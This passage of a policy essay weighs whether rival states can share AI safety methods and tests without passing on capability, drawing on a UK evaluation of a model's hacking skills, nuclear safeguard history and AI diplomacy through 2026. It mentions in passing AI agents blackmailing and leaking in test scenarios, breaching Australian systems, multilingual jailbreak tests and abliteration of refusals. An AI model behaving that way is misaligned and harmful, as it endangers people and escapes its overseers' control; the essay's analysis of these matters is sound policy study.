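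The result for bias differs from that of Ren and colleagues, who found most bias benchmarks only weakly related to capability. Such results depend heavily on the questions used. One item in a popular bias test states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias.

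The evidence is thinner for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more academic knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 60%). These models were also worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%), but that correlation weakened to −16% when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If that holds up, rivals will need more help with safety as their models improve, but a leading state will also be most reluctant to help them then.

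### Why evaluations are the hard case

A test for dangerous abilities has to contain some dangerous knowledge, so sharing it carries a risk even though measuring a model doesn't improve it. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like, and the questions and answer key reveal both. Testers can instead ask about related but less hazardous knowledge, as in the weapons benchmark in the table above. This makes the test safer to publish, but a good score then shows only that the model might also have the more dangerous knowledge.

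Testers can't easily separate harmful abilities from useful ones. The skill that lets a model tutor chemistry students can also help someone do harm, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out. A government that wanted an AI for cyberattacks could train many versions of a model and keep the one that scored highest on a rival's hacking test.

A careful tester also tries to draw out a model's best performance, because a weak test could miss a dangerous ability. Some of the techniques for doing this work on almost any task. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their models. A state that shared its newest techniques might improve a rival's models without any change to their parameters.

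Vulnerability reports are a clear example of safety knowledge that can pass on capability. If a model finds a weakness in hospital software, the company that makes the software needs to know where it is and how to trigger it, which is also what an attacker needs. The usual solution is to tell the company first and the public after the repair, but a published repair can still guide attackers, as the attacks on old versions of Firefox showed.

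Even a private warning is risky between rival states, because a government that learns of a weakness in widely used software might exploit it instead of having it fixed. Axios reports that both the United States and China are testing how well frontier models attack computers.

### What Britain published about Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide how much to publish about a test of this kind. Anthropic had given it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking problems, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the same test it later gave to Chinese open-weight models. Mythos Preview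 was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI published enough about the test conditions for readers to judge these numbers. It gave the number of attempts and the amount of text the model could process in each, and explained why the simulation was easier than a real attack. No defenders were active, as in the later tests, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results showed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network.

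The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial control equipment. In May a newer version completed the second simulation in three of ten attempts and the first in six, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Because results can go out of date this quickly, a government that relies on other people's results has to keep receiving them.

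The April report contains no attack code and doesn't describe the weaknesses the model exploited. AISI didn't list what it had held back, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of anything worse. Defenders could still follow the report's advice to install security updates, restrict access and keep good logs, because none of these requires knowledge of a particular attack. Attackers may have learned a little too. The report shows the model kept making progress as it processed more text, so a bigger budget would probably be worth the money.

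Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, so few people could use it. Besides AISI, the US National Security Agency was testing it by May, according to Axios. The agency conducts much of America's electronic spying, so testing how well the model attacks could help it choose tools for its own attacks as well as defend against other people's.

Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in late April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports. She intended to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and said that in July Britain would publish good practice for testing models. Kendall was offering to share methods. AISI tests Anthropic's models by agreement with the company, so it probably could not have let French or German officials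 use Mythos Preview without Anthropic's consent.

France, Germany and Canada are British allies, so their interest is little evidence of what rivals would share privately. But people in China can also read the public report, so AISI presumably judged that these results, at this level of detail, were safe for a rival to have.

### When does sharing lower the risk?

Suppose a state thinks that a rival has a 40% chance of deploying a system powerful enough to cause a global disaster, and that such a system would have a 20% chance of causing one. The risk of disaster is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. The state has a safety method that would cut the 20% to 10%, but sharing it would also make the rival's systems work better, so the rival would be more likely to deploy such a system.

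Sharing lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of deploying stays below 80%, because at 80% the total risk is back to 8% (0.8 × 0.1). The next table compares this with a weaker method, which reduces the chance of disaster after deployment only to 15%.

| Rival's chance of deploying after sharing | Total risk with the stronger method | Total risk with the weaker method |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 6% |
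| 50% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 6% | 9% |
| 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 90% | 9% | 13.5% |

Sharing the weaker method does more harm than good if it raises the rival's chance of deploying above about 53%. Sharing reduces risk only if it cuts the danger of each deployment by a larger factor than it raises the chance of deployment. The best candidate for help is therefore a rival that will probably deploy anyway, because its chance of deploying has less room to rise. If the rival's chance had been 60% from the start, the risk would have been 12%, and the stronger method would have reduced it to 10% even if sharing it made deployment certain.

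The sum counts only disasters, though, and governments also care about relative power. Suppose the state considers a rival's success (deployment without disaster) a quarter as bad as a disaster. This corresponds to the enmity in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose also that sharing the stronger method raises the rival's chance of deploying from 40% to 50%.

Without sharing, there is an 8% chance of disaster and a 32% chance that the rival succeeds. If the state considers the rival's success a quarter as bad as a disaster, this is as bad as a 16% chance of disaster. With sharing, the chances are 5% and 45%, which is as bad as 16.25%. The state would keep the method to itself, even though sharing it would make disaster less likely. If the method didn't make deployment more likely, the figure with sharing would be only 13%, and the state would share. A small capability externality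 can therefore prevent an exchange that would have made the world safer.

The sum also leaves out several other possibilities. The sharing state might respond to a smaller lead by taking fewer precautions with its own systems. The rival might never use the safety method, or might use it and become reckless because it feels protected. A method that gives the rival better control of its AI prevents accidents but could also help it do harm on purpose. The method might leak to other countries. If sharing brings a deployment forward by a year, everyone has a year less to prepare.

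No government knows these probabilities, and two advisers could easily disagree about whether a method would raise the chance of deployment by 2 percentage points or by 30. Bucknall and colleagues' ratings of "minimal" and "moderate" don't translate into percentages, but they do suggest where the increase is likely to be small.

### Sharing by degrees

A state that is unsure whether sharing would pass on capability can share part of what it knows, and the most cautious option is to share testing methods without results. Two governments could agree on how many attempts a model gets, how long it may work and how to score it, and then each could test its own models. Inspect and Project Moonshot already let anyone run tests without learning how other people's models did. The governments could keep questions about weapons to themselves, which would also stop developers from training their models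 on the answers. But neither government would learn anything about the other's systems this way, so separate testing does little to reduce mutual fear.

Other countries can use results without details, like those in the Mythos Preview report, to judge how worried to be. But they have to trust the numbers, and a number without context can mislead. Wang and colleagues studied a benchmark on which models judge whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scored 0.69, better than five of the 21 real models. Three agent-safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders. A useful summary therefore has to include what the test measured and under what conditions.

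Precise scores would also show rivals how close their race is. Two governments might do better to tell each other only whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold, though even that would reveal some information about a model near the threshold.

The most extensive form of sharing is supervised access, in which a foreign tester could examine a model on computers its owner controls, without receiving a copy. Early trials suggest that a secure computing environment can also keep the tester's questions private. The owner could make the model harder to copy through its answers by limiting the number of questions and recording them.

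The two sides can also restrict what a visit reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might let a visitor confirm one claim about a model and nothing else. The visitor would still need some assurance that the model being tested was the one its owner actually uses. Bucknall and colleagues think such joint tests would give a rival more opportunity to do harm than shared benchmarks would, but that any harm would be unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

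## What does the nuclear record show about sharing safety technology?

Governments have already had to decide whether to share safety technology for nuclear weapons. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war, so a state with good safeguards has a reason to share them, even with an enemy. The United States shared its safeguards in some cases and refused in others. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) tries to explain why.

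Ding compares four American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology, using archives and interviews with people close to the decisions. He argues that the complexity of the technology determines whether help is feasible, whereas earlier explanations focused on the political cost of helping a rival and the risk of spreading weapons skills. Competent engineers can build their own version of a simple device from an outline, but a complex one takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up on the job and can't fully write down. Specialists have to pass it on in long conversations about real equipment, and either side might give away how its weapons work.

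Complex help is still possible in Ding's account, but only if scientists from the two countries have worked together enough to trust each other.

| Recipient and period | Technology | Earlier work between weapons scientists | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Almost none | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Almost none | Withheld |
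| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a simple coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The people holding the weapon can't set it off without a code from higher up the chain of command. The United States wanted such locks partly because it kept many weapons in Europe, some for use by allied forces. In 1960 a visiting US congressional group found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in the NATO commands, including those meant for American troops.

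Kennedy's officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably hit the United States or its allies. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea publicly at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Soviet engineers who understood the principle could design locks for their own weapons without seeing an American circuit diagram, and knowing that American weapons had locks didn't help anyone unlock them.

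Later PALs would have been much harder to share. They sit deep inside the weapon, so nobody can bypass them without taking it apart. An engineer describing how to build one would have to explain which components it protects and how those components work. Sensors that keep a warhead from arming until it has gone through the acceleration of a real missile flight raise the same problem. They have to match the missile and warhead, so useful advice about them soon becomes advice about weapon design.

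The Soviet Union later put locks on its weapons. But its leaders had their own reasons to control their officers tightly, so it is hard to say how much difference the American hint made. Ding's study is better evidence that the United States could share the idea safely than that sharing it prevented an accident.

Locks may also make a government more willing to spread out its weapons or keep them ready to fire, which can make the arsenal easier to use. Kennedy's order covered both weapons already with NATO commands and weapons the United States had yet to send them.

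### Where the United States held back

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China and the United States began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. China was a latecomer and eager to learn. Their weapons laboratories were also in contact in the 1990s, but this ended amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear spying. Despite this contact, the United States did not share its complex warhead safeguards with China in that period.

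Contact on the security of nuclear materials continued after that, and in 2016 the two governments opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

The United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal but, after considering it, decided against sharing the locks known as PALs. David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on this help since the September 11 attacks. The money paid for equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, which protect a storage site without requiring anyone to discuss what is inside. Pakistani officials were wary of PALs too, because they feared that an American lock might contain a hidden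 way to disable their weapons. Joint AI projects raise the same worry about sabotage, although in this case it was the recipient who had it.

The United States went much further with Russia. The two governments agreed in 1994 to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads, and their weapons laboratories worked together on both for more than a decade. Their scientists already knew each other from the last years of the Cold War, when they met to measure each other's nuclear explosions.

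### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had still not approved it in the late 1980s, ostensibly because nobody could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that the usual method estimated an explosion's yield from its seismic waves, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. The hot rock under Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock under the Soviet test sites does, so the formula exaggerated Soviet yields. It had also overestimated an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The US government corrected for only about half of the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites, and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely"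 violations.

In 1988 the two governments agreed to compare methods on one nuclear test in each country. The Americans favoured a technique called CORRTEX, which works as follows:

1. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it.
2. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up.
3. Instruments record how fast the cable gets shorter, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading.
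4. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the surrounding rock.

The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present, and the second at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. That day, a US government statement said the experiments had shown the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). But in Nevada, CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty, while Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. American officials insisted that the explosion had been below the treaty's limit.

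This kind of check can't be kept entirely separate from the weapon. According to van der Vink and Paine, the position of the bomb in its canister could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. To measure the yield accurately, the visitors needed to know a good deal about the bomb's surroundings, and the host had to accept rules about where to put it. The two sides therefore had to negotiate how much to disclose for the sake of accuracy.

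Van der Vink and Paine also doubt that accuracy was the real issue. In 1988, a research office of the US Congress had found that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurements. CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because someone has to install its cable in advance. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials promoted it to delay a complete ban on testing, and they quote a former Pentagon official who described that strategy. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, but the official had served in the administration he was criticising.

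Even so, the experiment probably helped. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the two tests with making that approval possible. It also describes them as the first time scientists from the rival weapons laboratories could work together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the measurements. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, called the experiments the key to all the collaborations that followed.

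These are the memories of people who were proud to have taken part. Relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and without that improvement neither government would have let the other's scientists near a nuclear test. The friendships may have made the later exchanges on warhead safety easier, but relations between the governments had begun to improve before both.

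### How much four cases can support

Ding's cases fit his theory, but other facts could also explain why Russia got help that China and Pakistan did not. Russia already had a large and advanced arsenal, so it had less to gain from American secrets. After the Soviet collapse, the United States was also unusually afraid that Russian weapons would be stolen or sold. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the United States to help countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers build nuclear weapons, and officials worried that sharing PALs with Pakistan might break the treaty.

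The claim about simple technology depends on the Soviet case alone. Separating the effect of complexity from other factors would require several cases in which the United States offered the same rival both simple and complex help at about the same time. The Pakistani case comes closest, since Pakistan received help with fences and helicopters but no locks, and it supports Ding.

Van der Vink and Paine describe a counterexample. During talks on a complete test ban in 1979, the United States proposed setting up an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new controls on technology exports ruled out supplying the equipment. Political relations decided the matter, as the older explanations would predict, even though a seismograph is far simpler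 than a modern warhead lock and reveals nothing about American weapons.

In all four of Ding's cases, the same country also gave the help, and some attempts may still be secret. The four cases are good evidence that rivals can share safety technology, because one clear success is enough to show that. But a government can't learn from them how often sharing works, or whether complexity matters more than trust, law or fear.

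### Nuclear help and weapons programmes

None of these cases shows whether well-meant help ends up contributing to weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined this question in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), using data on far more countries. They studied the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that some researchers want to copy for AI. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in fields such as medicine, farming and energy, and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to bombs.

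Brown and Kaplow collected data on the programme's projects and compared them with states' decisions to pursue nuclear weapons since 1972. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. The relationship was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

Showing that the help caused the programmes is harder, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has more reason to ask for it. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb, and that 8 of them ask for fuel-cycle help, compared with 27 of the other 90. Of the 35 countries that get help, 23% would then have a weapons programme, compared with 3% of the rest, even if the help changed no one's plans. Researchers can adjust for signs of this intention, such as a hostile neighbour, but they can't observe the intention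 itself. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can also change the result.

Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He argued that a civilian nuclear programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but also makes a secret weapons project easier to detect and sanctions more damaging to the country. Miller studied energy programmes and Brown and Kaplow studied a particular kind of aid, so both could be right.

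For AI, the more important limit is that fuel-cycle help isn't safety help. It teaches people to handle the material that bombs are made of, so its nearest equivalent in AI would be help with training powerful models. Brown and Kaplow's finding is a good reason to look at what a cooperation programme teaches, whatever its stated purpose, but it provides little evidence about the danger of sharing safety technology such as a lock.

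### What carries over to AI

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of PALs to AI. It suggests that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. RAND thinks the United States may do better to leave out technical matters and concentrate on risk management protocols or incident reporting, to avoid passing on capability. That is more cautious than what the United States did in 1962, when it gave away a technical idea.

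Some AI safeguards resemble the early PAL. A company could require two people to approve an agent's access to the internet, or cut the agent off automatically if it tries to leave its test environment. These controls work outside the model without changing it, so an engineer could describe them in a page without revealing how the company trained the model, and a rival could build its own version.

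Other safeguards are more like the later locks. Some researchers, for example, try to detect deception by examining the calculations inside a model. To help a rival do this well, they would probably have to work with its model or demonstrate the method on one of their own, and either could reveal how the model was built. Ding's theory predicts that help of this kind will have to wait until the researchers know each other well.

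The theory fits less well where a safety method is simple to describe but changes the model itself. A nuclear safeguard that can be explained in a short speech is unlikely to improve the bomb, but RLHF is easy to describe and made AI models more useful as well as more obedient. So before sharing an AI safety method, a government has to consider whether the method can be separated from what makes the model capable, as well as whether it is easy to explain.

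Text is also easy to pass on. In 1962 a description of a PAL was useful only to the few governments that had nuclear weapons, but thousands of developers could try out a new method for training AI, including some that neither government meant to share it with.

AI developers also have less safety technology to share. American engineers had a working lock before they described it to anyone, and they could test whether it stayed shut. Nobody has an equally dependable way to keep a highly capable AI under control. In the Joint Verification Experiment, physicists could compare their estimates with a yield that the host had measured from the explosion's radioactive debris. In an AI version, American and Chinese testers could try both countries' methods on a model from each and find out whether the methods agreed, but they would have no independent measurement of how dangerous the models were.

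Private companies also hold most of the important knowledge about AI. American law treats nuclear weapons design as a government secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even though contractors have long run the weapons laboratories. Kennedy's officials could therefore decide what to tell the Soviet Union. A president who wanted to give China an AI company's best method of containing its agents would first have to get it from the company, which might regard it as a trade secret. The company could also publish the method without asking the president, unless export controls or secrecy rules prevented it. The American and Soviet governments could send their own weapons scientists to Nevada and Semipalatinsk, but with AI, many of the people who would have to build that kind of trust work for competing companies.

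## What has international coordination delivered so far?

Trust between American and Soviet weapons scientists grew partly out of joint tests. Since 2023, governments have tried several kinds of joint work on AI. Four questions help to judge how much each effort has done about catastrophic risk:

1. Are both the United States and China in it?
2. Does it bind anyone, so that a government or company that broke its word would face a penalty?
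3. Does it pass on information that the recipients could not have read anyway?
4. Has any government or developer changed its conduct because of it?

Changes in conduct are the hardest to establish, because a company may do what it promised for unrelated reasons. An effort that fails all four tests can still make a later agreement easier.

### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) connects government bodies that test AI. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

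In November 2024, the members ran a pilot test on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. American, British and Singaporean experts led the test, which covered the model's general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts that a supplied text doesn't contain. The members wanted to learn what institutes have to agree on before they can reproduce one another's results.

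In February 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise on whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants later described it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026):

1. They translated risky requests into ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, which gave them over 6,000 new prompts. The requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, and some were jailbreaks.
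2. They put the prompts to two open-weight models.
3. Another AI model judged whether the answers were acceptable.
4. Human reviewers assessed answers as well, which showed how far the participants could rely on the AI judge.

The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. A test in English alone can therefore miss a weakness that matters in Kenya or Malaysia, or one that an attacker anywhere could exploit by translating a request.

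A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for hacking. Testing agents was so new that the participants focused on testing methods and paid little attention to the models' scores. Differences in method could lead two governments to disagree about whether a model is dangerous, even if neither has made a mistake. For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will see it succeed 20% of the time, while one that allows five independent attempts will see at least one success 67% of the time.

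The network has shared useful knowledge about testing, which is among the safest kinds of knowledge to share, but much less about particular dangers. Australia and the United States are both members, yet Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach from a ministerial adviser. The first two exercises used open-weight models, which any institute could have downloaded and tested alone. This made cooperation easy because no company had to grant access, but nobody learned anything about unreleased systems.

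American participation also seems to have weakened. The American institute helped lead the pilot, but the papers on the two later exercises list the other nine members as participants and not the United States. In July 2026 the network issued a best-practice document, which can help institutes test models well but can't make developers submit to tests. The network's work has probably changed how some governments test models, but there is no well-known case of a developer delaying or altering a model because of it.

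### Shared assessments of the risks

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a common account of the evidence. They commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations backed it.

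China was one of them. The United States had supported the 2025 edition but declined to back the new one, Time magazine reported in February 2026. The practical loss is small, because American scientists still contributed and American officials can still read the report. The political loss may be greater, because in the race models restraint is easier when competitors recognise the same danger, and a shared assessment can help them recognise it only if both governments take it seriously.

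The report collects research that is mostly public already. This helps countries that can't afford their own team of specialists, but it doesn't include what a company recently found in an unreleased model. It also goes out of date quickly, as its judgement about loss of control did.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body of this kind, a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on AI outside the military domain. The panel is meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against, although the panel includes both American and Chinese scientists.

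The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, including the many countries that would suffer from a catastrophe but belong to neither NAAIMES nor any other small group. Members can use the dialogue to compare experience, but it has no power to set rules or require developers to answer questions.

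Agreeing on the facts can help governments agree on action. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention two years later. But emissions kept rising for decades, so the precedent also shows that a shared assessment achieves little if acting on it is expensive.

### Four summits and the Seoul promises

The 2023 Bletchley summit was the first in a series of AI summits. The table shows whether the two leading AI powers endorsed the main government statement at each one.

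| Summit | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | A declaration on risks, and the request for a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | Safety promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | A voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries |

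Both countries signed the same statement again in New Delhi in 2026, but it was mainly about economic growth and wider access to AI, with safety as one theme among several. At Bletchley, governments had acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm. Britain had also refused to sign in Paris, partly because it wanted the statement to deal more fully with national security. Rivals are more likely to sign the same text when it asks less of them, which may explain some of the wide support in New Delhi.

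The Seoul meeting is the best evidence that a summit changed what companies do. Sixteen developers, including China's Z.ai, promised that by the Paris summit nine months later they would publish plans defining which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such plans in March 2025, none of them Chinese. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so nine were new. A public deadline probably led some companies to publish sooner. But the EU was also preparing legal duties, and smaller companies may simply have copied the leaders.

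Companies that made voluntary safety promises each chose their own limits, and nobody could punish them for crossing those limits. California and the EU have since made part of this practice law by requiring large developers to have a plan for catastrophic risk. A voluntary promise can therefore matter more than it first seems if it gives legislators a working practice to copy.

### The Paris Declaration

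In September 2026 the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI, and a non-binding appeal, "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", appeared the same month. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting declaration credited both the Security Council meeting and the appeal with helping to lay the groundwork.

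The Élysée calls the text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI.

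On either count, the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are missing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but his government didn't sign. According to estimates Lambert cites, Google and Meta together have about twice as much AI computing power as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The signatories made three main commitments:

1. **Common evaluation.** They will build a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They agreed to publish test findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format, and to set up a public repository.
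2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known. They will also build ways to shut down models under their control. Governments recognise that the law should settle who answers for large-scale damage, including damage abroad.
3. **Warnings.** Governments, researchers and developers are to share information and set up early-warning systems. Governments will also offer confidential channels to whistleblowers, including company employees.

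The promise about shutdowns is the most substantial because it covers models in training and internal use, which most national laws don't cover. The other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a reluctant company could easily decline. They acknowledge the danger of abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but don't say what they will do about it. Some signatories publish or host open-weight models, so a firm promise would have required them to give something up.

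The wording is weakest on serious incidents, where the Medicare breach showed that firm commitments are most needed. The signatories recognise "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for a warning and don't say who must receive it. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires little in a country that has few such standards for frontier models.

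Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement, and adds that it contains no shared risk limits. Two companies could therefore find the same dangerous ability in their models, make opposite decisions about releasing them, and both claim to have kept their commitments. On the day of the meeting, Macron said he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, alerts and responsibility. That doesn't answer CeSIA's complaint, because the declaration provides for no inspections and no penalty for breaking a commitment.

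It is too early to tell whether anyone will behave differently. The promise of a repository of test results will be fairly easy to check, by seeing whether it contains comparable results from several countries by late 2027.

### From Beijing to a channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials have held AI talks separate from these larger meetings, under President Biden and again in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mistakenly describes the September talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

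The latest round of contact centered on President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributes much of the interest in an AI safety protocol to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. Chinese officials first treated the model as American hype or an excuse to restrict China's access. They later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed.

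So fear of a rival's capabilities can encourage talks as well as a race. Paul Triolo, another specialist in the same forum, thought Washington should at least consider including China in arrangements for using such models defensively. The summit produced no major breakthrough on technology.

On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an alert system. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that it would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Leaving them out was probably sensible, because a dispute over chips could have blocked an agreement that both governments wanted.

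Four days later, Trump seemed to rule out any result from the summit in Washington. He did not expect it to put guardrails around AI, and Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. Yet on 26 September both governments announced the incident channel. The announcement is compatible with Trump's remarks, since a channel lets governments talk about AI without restricting anyone who builds it.

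China's foreign ministry said Trump and Xi had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a China–US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The White House described much the same result but called the technology "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on this term, though China kept "AI" in its name for the dialogue.

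The one-page Chinese statement gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). It also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the important questions were what counts as an incident and who staffs each end of the line. An official who sees a stolen model, a hacked power station and a market crash needs to know which of them to report.

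The channel could be most useful in a crisis between the United States and China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's agents got into Australian systems. The affected country would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A message that an experiment had gone wrong might prevent retaliation, but only if that country believed it, and a real attacker would have good reason to send the same message. The channel would work better if the two sides had already used it for smaller incidents and could verify some of each other's claims.

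VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency line was still not operational in November and that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can be quick when the right people are available, but it is less reliable in the middle of the night or after one of them has lost their job.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

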